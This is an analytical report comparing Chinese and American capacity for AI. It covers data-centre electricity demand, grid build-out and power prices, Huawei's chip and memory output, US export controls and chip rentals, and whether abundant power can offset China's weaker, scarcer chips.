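BloombergNEF projects that data centres will use about 2% of Chinese electricity in 2030 and almost 7% of American electricity. It expects them to account for 6% of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, and 38% of the growth in American demand.

Two per cent of China's planned total would be about 270 TWh, or a constant load of about 30 GW. BloombergNEF's forecasts may be low, since Smith and colleagues expect data centres to use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030. If BloombergNEF's forecast for China were too low by the same proportion as its American one, data centres would still use less than 4% of China's electricity.

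The rest of the Chinese economy uses much more electricity than data centres do, and its demand is also growing. Industry and construction use 64% of China's electricity. The country's total consumption rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, roughly as much as all the world's data centres used that year, which was about 485 TWh according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review.

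Even a very large training run would make little difference to the national grid. The largest run of 2030 might need 19 GW of firm capacity. China adds that much in about ten weeks, and the United States in a little more than a year.

### Getting a connection

Fishman told The Business Times that connecting a new data centre to the grid is "a non-issue in China". That is one consultant's judgement, but it fits what Ma heard on her tour of the country's AI hubs. State-owned companies run the grid, and the government plans lines and power stations years ahead of demand. State Grid, the largest of these companies, plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan (about $570 billion) between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years, according to the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* (2026).

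China also moves electricity over much longer distances than the United States does. By 2025 it had 24 direct-current and 21 alternating-current lines at ultra-high voltage, which reduces transmission losses, according to China Energy News. The provinces sent each other 2,124 TWh that year, about a fifth of national consumption. Shanghai's economic commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) reported that the city produced 52% of the electricity it used. China's national planners can approve a line across several provinces. American lines need permits from each state they cross, which delays them.

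The government plans to increase the capacity of its west-to-east lines from 340 GW to more than 420 GW by 2030, though the present lines don't run full. In 2025, China's direct-current lines carried only 52% of the energy they could have. They also carry a lot of coal power, because the wind and solar bases in the west need other plants to keep supply steady. Coal generates 42% of the electricity those bases send out, according to research cited by Patel and Liu.

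### Moving the computing west

Sending data is cheaper than sending electricity. In 2021 the Chinese government launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which places data centres near cheap land and power in the western provinces and connects them to eastern cities by fibre. According to the Beijing Review article, building and running a data centre in the west costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east. The programme assigns model training, data storage and film rendering to the west and keeps services that need an instant response near their users.

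Sending a request from Shanghai to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away in western China would add about 20 milliseconds to the round trip. The delay matters for online games or financial trading but hardly for a chatbot that needs several seconds to write its answer. Distance is a bigger problem for customers who have to move huge files and for operators who need skilled staff in remote places.

Operators have also built data centres that few customers wanted to use. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that, according to Chinese media, up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. Some investors had built remote training clusters just as demand shifted towards inference. The idle share is probably lower now that Chinese models have many more users, but the unused centres show that cheap power alone doesn't attract customers.

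The latest method is to connect a data centre directly to a wind or solar farm. In May 2026 China started its first large project of this kind at Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia. It has 500 MW of solar, and another 1.5 GW of wind is planned (Xie 2026, *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*). At China's average capacity factors, these 2 GW would supply only about 0.4 GW on average, though Ningxia's strong sun and wind should raise that somewhat. The data centres will need power from the grid or a lot of batteries on still nights.

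The government's wider energy plan promotes more such direct lines for computing centres and the placement of large computing hubs beside new energy bases. The lines are mainly meant to use wind and solar power that might otherwise be wasted and to make computing less dependent on coal, whereas private plants in the United States are mainly a way around a slow grid. The IEA estimates that coal still generates about 70% of the electricity that Chinese data centres use.

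### Prices and subsidies

Electricity is cheaper in China than in America, but by less than some comparisons suggest. In Guangdong, a southern province with some of the country's biggest technology companies, customers in the power market paid an average of 0.380 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2025 (5.4 cents at seven yuan to the dollar), 14.2% less than in 2024, according to the Guangdong Power Exchange Centre (广东电力交易中心, 2026). This price appears to cover only the electricity itself. If network charges add 0.15 to 0.20 yuan, a Guangdong customer pays about 7.6 to 8.3 cents, around 10% to 20% less than the 9.0 to 9.5 cents that RaboResearch estimates for American data centres using grid power.

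Power is cheaper in western China. Xie, an independent economist in Shanghai, puts the average lifetime cost of solar power in China at about two cents per kilowatt-hour, and says that sending it from the western deserts to the east can easily double the cost. The two-cent figure covers power only while the sun shines, so a data centre that runs all night also has to pay for batteries or coal.

Xie concludes that AI models are becoming interchangeable and that electricity, which he calls the main cost of AI services, will decide the contest. At OpenAI's Frontier campus, however, a year of American grid electricity would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with $7.6 billion for capital. A Chinese operator that paid five cents per kilowatt-hour would save about $0.45 billion per gigawatt each year. That saving would matter in a price war between companies selling similar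 services, but it is far too small to decide who can train the best model.

Local governments nevertheless compete on price. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had introduced subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips. Centres using Nvidia's chips did not qualify. Technology companies had complained that Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work, were raising their costs.

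Suppose a job takes 100 MWh on foreign chips and 150 MWh on domestic ones, and electricity costs 400 yuan per MWh. The electricity costs 40,000 yuan on the foreign chips and 60,000 yuan on the domestic ones. A 50% subsidy cuts the domestic bill to 30,000 yuan. A subsidy of that size covers the cost of the extra electricity as long as the domestic chips use no more than twice as much as the foreign ones.

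The subsidy is small compared with the cost of the equipment. A 100 MW data centre that ran constantly would pay about 350 million yuan a year for electricity at the same price, and the subsidy would save it about 175 million yuan ($25 million). A site of that size would cost roughly $2.9 billion at Frontier's cost per gigawatt, so the yearly saving is less than 1% of the investment. The subsidy removes a reason to prefer Nvidia's chips, but it does little for a company that can't buy enough domestic chips to fill its data centre.

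## How much AI compute can China make or buy?

Cheap electricity helps a company only if it has chips to run. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which designs most of China's AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Their rated computing power, or compute, will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with the compute of 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much. Chinese companies can also buy foreign chips or rent them in other countries, but by late November 2026 Nvidia had stopped its legal sales to China and a new American rule had restricted renting.

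### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and supplies it with the model's data. HBM is a stack of memory dies, which lets the chip read far more data per second than it could from ordinary memory. In the last step, called packaging, a factory mounts the logic die and memory on a silicon base that connects them with thousands of fine wires.

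The United States and its allies restrict some of these steps much more than others. The table draws on Epoch AI and on McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | What the controls block | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC | AI chips made abroad for Chinese designers; sales of the most advanced machines for printing circuits | SMIC, and factories that Huawei is building |
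| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Advanced HBM since December 2024; some of the tools for making it | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | Few of the tools | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, AMD | Chips as good as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 or better, with a few exceptions | Huawei, Cambricon and others |

SMIC lacks the best printing machines, so it has to expose each layer of a chip several times, which is slow and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025) reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that fewer than half of SMIC's chips at this level work, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

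Defects matter more as a die gets bigger, because a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI's example is a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, of which 70% work:

> share of dies that work = 0.7 ^ (area in mm² ÷ 137)

Only 12% of dies would work at 800 square millimetres, but about 35% would at 400, so the smaller size would give SMIC nearly three times as much working silicon from the same wafer. This is probably why Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, while its predecessor, the 910C, had two of about 665. The drawback is that the new chip does less arithmetic than the old one.

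### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output from its memory supply, because Huawei runs out of memory first. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the export controls took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung sold 11.4 million of these stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

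Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB). The rest is a matter of subtraction:

| Huawei's stock of foreign HBM | Million GB |
|---|---|
| Bought by all Chinese companies | 208 |
| Huawei's share, which Epoch AI assumes was 80% | 166 |
| Used in late 2024 and 2025, with one package in five failing | 122 |
| Left for 2026 | 45 |

A 910C needs 128 GB of HBM, so after the same packaging losses the remainder is enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips for HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025. That addition is speculative because it is based on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China.

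The stockpile runs out this year. Huawei's other chips use newly smuggled memory or memory made by CXMT, China's largest memory maker, or the smaller XMC. The next table uses Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number of chips, and the last column multiplies that number by each chip's rated performance.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper Chinese memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
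| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These add up to 870,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's total. Half the chips are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's request. That stage needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. Training needs more data from memory, so the compute suited to training is closer to 490,000 H100-equivalents, and only a quarter of that uses Chinese HBM.

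Even that quarter is in doubt. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said who supplied its memory. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips would require CXMT and XMC to have already delivered a good deal of HBM.

Huawei's expected revenue is a rough check on Epoch AI's volumes for the other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* gives prices at the start of 2026 of about 60,000 yuan for a 950PR and 90,000 for a 910C. At those prices, Epoch AI's volumes of the two chips would earn about 84 billion yuan, or $12 billion, which matches Huawei's forecast but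 leaves no revenue for the 950DT. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for that chip by September, and selling 320,000 of them would add over $11 billion, so it probably didn't expect to deliver many before 2027.

The count also omits Chinese makers other than Huawei and American makers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute at about 80%, so Cambricon, Alibaba and the rest might add 220,000 H100-equivalents. The American omission is larger, since Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. H100-equivalents also measure only rated performance, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature.

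### Other estimates

McGuire, who wants the United States to keep its export controls, made two sets of forecasts in December 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's middle case: chips | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute | under 3% | – | 1% |
| McGuire's high case: chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute | 5% | 4% | 2% |
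| Epoch AI: chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| Share of Nvidia's compute | – | under 4% | – |

McGuire described the high case as very aggressive, but for 2025 it matches Epoch AI's later estimate, and Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000. His middle case was too low by half. The error makes little difference to his argument, because he calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

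In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make far more logic dies than Huawei could use. They expected SMIC to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, of which Huawei would need at most 20,000 for its AI chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year with enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The lower estimate is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, though Epoch AI's total is higher, mostly because of the 950PR. Patel and colleagues mentioned slower memory as a way around the HBM shortage but considered it unsuitable for leading models.

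Patel and colleagues may have been too confident about the logic dies. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, and they expected it to use the last of them by mid-2026. Since then Huawei has had to rely on SMIC. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend chip takes eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, against about three for similar TSMC chips. The bank also expects Huawei's production of 950PRs to fall short of demand.

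### Memory now, performance later

After 2026, Huawei's output depends mainly on how fast CXMT can expand. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of this memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers take more, and that it takes five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip.

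| Scenario | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 0.12 million | 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The smuggling scenario is meant to test the limit. It would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price for the memory, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. In the 2030 scenario, China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by then too, so Huawei's share would be lower than the table shows. But the 2028 figure of 1 million leaves out chips like the 950PR, which don't need HBM. If Huawei keeps making those, its share will be above 1%.

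Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into two parts:

> gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per GB of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much compute as Huawei does, for a total compute gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 the memory gap is 11 times and the gap in compute per gigabyte is 9 times, for a total gap of about 100 times. The memory gap shrinks quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte grows so much that the total gap only halves.

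The figure of 9 is uncertain because it depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2028. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, but early reports said 1,000 GB. At 1,000 GB per chip, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, and its lead might be closer to 25 times than 100.

Huawei also plans to use a lot of memory in each chip. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reported in September that the next chip, the 960DT, would have 288 GB and arrive in the first quarter of 2027, well ahead of Huawei's earlier roadmap. The 288 GB is three times as much as in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year. If the 960DT has twice the arithmetic performance, as Huawei has promised for each generation, a given supply of HBM would produce a third less compute than it would in the 950DT.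 Huawei would be choosing chips that are good at inference over more total compute.

At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion operations a second, about 7 times as many as the 2 quadrillion of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects the ratio to grow to 17.5 in 2027. Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia, since it won't have a chip to match the B200 of late 2024 until the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

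Huawei can gain only so much from larger dies and packages, so its long-term plan is to stack logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China has skilled packaging companies, and foreign suppliers can still sell it most of the tools for bonding the layers. Huawei is trying the technique first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI doesn't expect a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked chips with denser layers for 2028.

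### The case for faster progress

Some evidence supports the view that China is catching up faster. Huang said in 2025 that China was "very, very close" behind, though he was lobbying at the time for permission to sell there. Blablová and Rahman doubted him, but they also found that the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold in 2025.

Their figure seems to contradict Epoch AI's 7, but they compared chips at 16-bit precision. Nvidia has since designed its chips to run much faster with shorter number formats. Developers increasingly use these formats, so the larger ratio is a better guide to the next few years. Number formats probably also explain why Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half the performance of an H100. The 950PR's 4-bit speed is about the same as the H100's 8-bit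 speed.

Chinese memory is improving too. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, CXMT has begun trial production of HBM3E, one generation behind the newest type. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month.

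Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have all ordered chips from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware, so demand is not what limits Huawei. Tom's Hardware also cites forecasts that Chinese companies would supply about half of the country's high-end AI chips in 2026 and eventually up to 80%. Because very few American chips are sold in China, those shares are a poor measure of how much compute the country has. Prices suggest that China is short of compute. Huawei raised its quote for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, and Mint's sources said that smuggled HBM costs several times what buyers outside China pay. Epoch AI calculated that a B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT, assuming a 950DT price of about $20,000. If the 950DT instead costs 250,000 yuan, or about $36,000, the B300 offers six times as much.

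Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips on its fastest network, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 in its next system. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best at connecting chips, but Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how well distant chips in the system communicate. In McGuire's high case, Huawei could build only about 600 of these systems by 2027, when Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 racks.

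### The H200s that China didn't want

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but faster memory, and more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government would collect a 25% tariff as they passed through the country.

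Early in 2026, the analyst Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected H200s to supply about 60% of the total and Huawei's Chinese-made chips another quarter. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit performance of an H200, so his central forecast implies sales of nearly half a million H200s.

Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing withheld permission for large imports because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. In July an American official still described deliveries as minimal. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

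On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

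If each of the ten approved buyers received 10,000 H200s, about 100,000 reached China. If the $2.4 billion paid for exactly those chips, they cost $24,000 each, which is believable for an older model when a B300 costs about $40,000. If it paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they cost an implausibly low $4,000 each. So Nvidia has probably not been paid for most of the chips in Hong Kong, and China probably received about a fifth of the H200s that Grunewald expected.

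His forecast was reasonable about supply. The chips in Hong Kong alone exceed it, and if Beijing let them in, they would add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's output. McGuire had thought that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because the country was so short of compute. A year later Beijing was still refusing better chips, so it seems willing to accept a shortage to build up its own industry. Beijing could change its mind quickly, but Nvidia would now have to resume sales too. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make in any year until 2028 or 2029.

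### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent them in data centres abroad. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*, citing TechCrunch, reports that leading Chinese AI laboratories have used Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way, which Nvidia is not allowed to ship to China. Grunewald cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that ByteDance was the largest customer of Oracle's cloud business, and that their biggest joint cluster, in south-east Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s by summer 2026. That would be about 630,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of Huawei's output for the year.

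BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule covers any data centre in the world that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to such a site, and a site that already has the chips needs permission before it starts to offer that much compute to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

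Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so it scores 15,832, and the limit equals about 758 H100s. xAI used at least 100,000 H100s to train Grok 3. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a small service, but far fewer than a frontier training cluster needs.

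The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and gives operators that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It leaves foundries and packaging companies with fewer ways to show that a customer's chip is not an AI chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This matters for Chinese production too, because Huawei got its dies from TSMC by ordering through another company.

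Nobody has published a good count of how much compute Chinese companies rent. Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion in data centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is about 10% to 13% of Nvidia's present sales of roughly $460 billion a year. The same share of its 2026 output would be 2.2 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents, several times what Huawei makes. Some of the lost sales would be to customers in the five countries who have no Chinese connection, and Kress said other buyers would take the chips. This is only a rough indication, but it suggests that Chinese companies could lose more compute from this rule than from the end of H200 sales.

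Smuggling is harder to measure. Blablová and Rahman thought in 2025 that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably reached China illegally. More recently, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions B300s in a data centre that China Telecom was using. There's no sign that smugglers bring in enough chips to replace legal sales or rented clusters, but more buyers will turn to smugglers if the new rule works.

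| New compute for Chinese companies in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Other Chinese chip makers | about 220,000 |
| H200s delivered to mainland China | up to about 100,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000, not available |
| ByteDance's cluster in south-east Asia, if Oracle finished it as planned | about 630,000, rented |

Grunewald expected imported H200s to provide more than twice as much compute as Huawei's Chinese-made chips. The split has been almost the reverse, with Chinese makers supplying most of China's new compute, partly because Huawei found a use for slower memory.

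### What Chinese chips have done so far

In the best-known test of Chinese chips for training, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Its researchers had also found that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in practice, compared with 76% on paper.

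According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia had refined CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, for 12 years before Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN. Developers complained that CANN was poorly documented and crashed often, so many Chinese teams used Huawei's chips for inference and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western chips.

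Some Chinese models, however, were trained on domestic chips. The Chinese company iFlytek reportedly trained its Spark 3.5 model entirely on domestic hardware in January 2024 and a reasoning model, Spark X1, a year later. Huawei has also trained models on its Ascend chips, but its published runs used only a few thousand of them. These runs show that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it works at the scale of a frontier run.

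Huawei's chips have had more success in inference. DeepSeek optimised V4, its April 2026 model, for them, and Alibaba's and Tencent's cloud services offered it within hours of its release. MegaObzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, a report on a minor Russian technology site, says that DeepSeek has ordered 160,000 of the new 950DT chips for inference. If that is true, the order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

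The largest cluster built from Chinese chips is probably Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which has 100,000 of them. It had been running for more than a month by late August, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Li cites the cluster as evidence that China's grid gives the country an advantage and calls electricity America's weak point, but doesn't give the cluster's speed. If each chip matched an Ascend 950, the cluster would equal about 50,000 H100s, half the computing power of the cluster that trained Grok 3 in early 2025.

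Li also reports that Sugon 8000 could handle 5% to 10% of China's AI inference demand if it did nothing else. At that rate, meeting all of the country's demand would take 1 to 2 million of its chips, roughly as many as Huawei makes in a year. Demand is growing quickly, so inference could easily use most of the new supply and leave little for training.

### Each country's share

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, another American think tank, estimates that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%. Patel and colleagues had put the American share above 70%. The paper also estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world total. The AI Futures Project had put the leading American company's share at only 15% to 20%, and China's at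 15%.

China's 15% share of the world's stock included many Nvidia chips from the years when it could import them more freely, and that share is probably falling. Nvidia's chips and Broadcom's TPUs will add at least 25 million H100-equivalents to the world's supply in 2026, even if only one quarter of TPU shipments counts. Chinese makers and the delivered H200s add about 1.2 million, less than 5%. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, as fast as chip sales have been growing, and China receives 5% of the new chips, its share would fall from 15% to 9%. If smuggling raised its portion of the new chips to 10%, its share would still fall to 12%.

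Both results count only chips inside China. Chinese companies also rent chips in places like Malaysia, and a count by location assigns those chips to the host country. The new American rule is therefore likely to reduce the compute that Chinese companies can use by more than any fall in China's share would show.

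## Can more electricity make up for fewer and weaker chips?

Cheap power lets a country run less energy-efficient chips and link more of them into one machine. Once every chip is running, another gigawatt adds no computing power. China is in roughly that position, and Huawei has designed its machines to suit it.

### What Huawei gets for the extra power

*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a system that connects 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, so that any chip can exchange data quickly with any other. Nvidia's closest product at the time, the GB200 NVL72, did the same for 72 chips in one rack. The power figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

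| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit computing, quadrillion operations a second | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power, without site cooling | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per trillion operations a second | 1.87 W | 0.81 W | 2.3 |
| Power per terabyte a second of memory bandwidth | 455 W | 252 W | 1.8 |

Huawei needs about 230 chips and 335 kW to match one Nvidia rack, which has 72 chips and uses 145 kW. China can easily find the extra 190 kW, but the extra 158 or so chips are much harder to find.

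Huawei's system uses more power partly because its chips are made with an older manufacturing process, and partly because it connects them with light instead of copper wire, which takes 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar optical machine with 256 chips in 2022, then dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Patel and colleagues argue that a designer with plenty of electricity has less reason to avoid optics. The approach may also work in practice, as *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a claim that the system outperformed Nvidia's processors at running DeepSeek's R1 model.

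The 2.3-fold gap in efficiency is for 16-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the gap is about 4.6-fold, because Nvidia's chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while the 910C works no faster. The gap is probably growing too. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell chips in the table, though that figure may apply only to some kinds of work. Huawei did not disclose the efficiency of its newer Ascend systems when it announced them.

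### Could China power all the chips it makes?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. If each needs 1.5 kW, including its share of networking and cooling, together they need 2.25 GW. CloudMatrix uses 1.46 kW per chip before cooling and 1.75 to 2.0 kW with it, so 1.5 kW may be slightly low. However, half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which have smaller processors and slower memory and may need less power. The table compares the power needed under several assumptions with the capacity China added in 2025, using the stricter Chinese planning rates for firm capacity.

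| Power per chip, site included | All 1.5 million chips | Share of 543 GW nameplate added | Share of 119 GW firm added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kW | 2.25 GW | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 kW | 3.0 GW | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 3 kW | 4.5 GW | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Other Chinese makers would add perhaps a quarter to these totals. China still adds enough firm capacity in two weeks or less to run a year of Huawei's output. The bank Macquarie, cited in *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, estimates that through 2030 Chinese AI will need only 1% to 5% as much power as the country added in the previous five years, compared with 50% to 70% for the United States.

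Huawei would need about 39 million chips at this year's average performance to match Nvidia's 2026 output. Those chips would draw 59 to 78 GW, or half to two-thirds of the firm capacity China added in 2025. Supplying that much power would be a serious commitment that China could meet, but it has no prospect of making that many chips.

### How bad would an American shortage have to be?

The power argument says that Nvidia's customers will be unable to switch their chips on. The share that would have to sit idle before the two sides added equal amounts of computing is:

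> idle share = 1 − (Chinese additions ÷ American additions)

Huawei will make the equivalent of 0.88 million H100s this year and Nvidia 23 million, so on those figures alone an electricity shortage would have to idle 96% of Nvidia's output to bring it down to Huawei's level. This comparison is crude because Nvidia sells chips all over the world, Google and others design their own, and Chinese companies have other sources of chips. The next table corrects for these factors one at a time, in millions of H100-equivalents.

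| What the comparison includes | Chinese side | American side | Idle share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei against Nvidia | 0.88 | 23 | 96% |
| All Chinese makers and delivered H200s, against Nvidia and one quarter's TPUs | 1.2 | 25 | 95% |
| The same, with three-quarters of the American chips in the United States | 1.2 | 18.8 | 94% |
| Plus the cluster ByteDance planned to rent in south-east Asia | 1.8 | 18.8 | 90% |
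| Plus the H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 2.4 | 18.8 | 87% |

The three-quarters figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of where the world's AI computing was in 2025, and new chips may be going elsewhere in larger numbers. Huawei's chips also fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do, which would raise every percentage.

Forecasts from 2025 gave a wider range. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* relays projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The think tank projected that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if the US government allowed sales of advanced chips to China. To cancel the American lead in new computing power, a power shortage would have to idle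 97%, 90% or half of the new American chips, respectively. A shortage might idle half of them, but seems unlikely to idle 90% or more.

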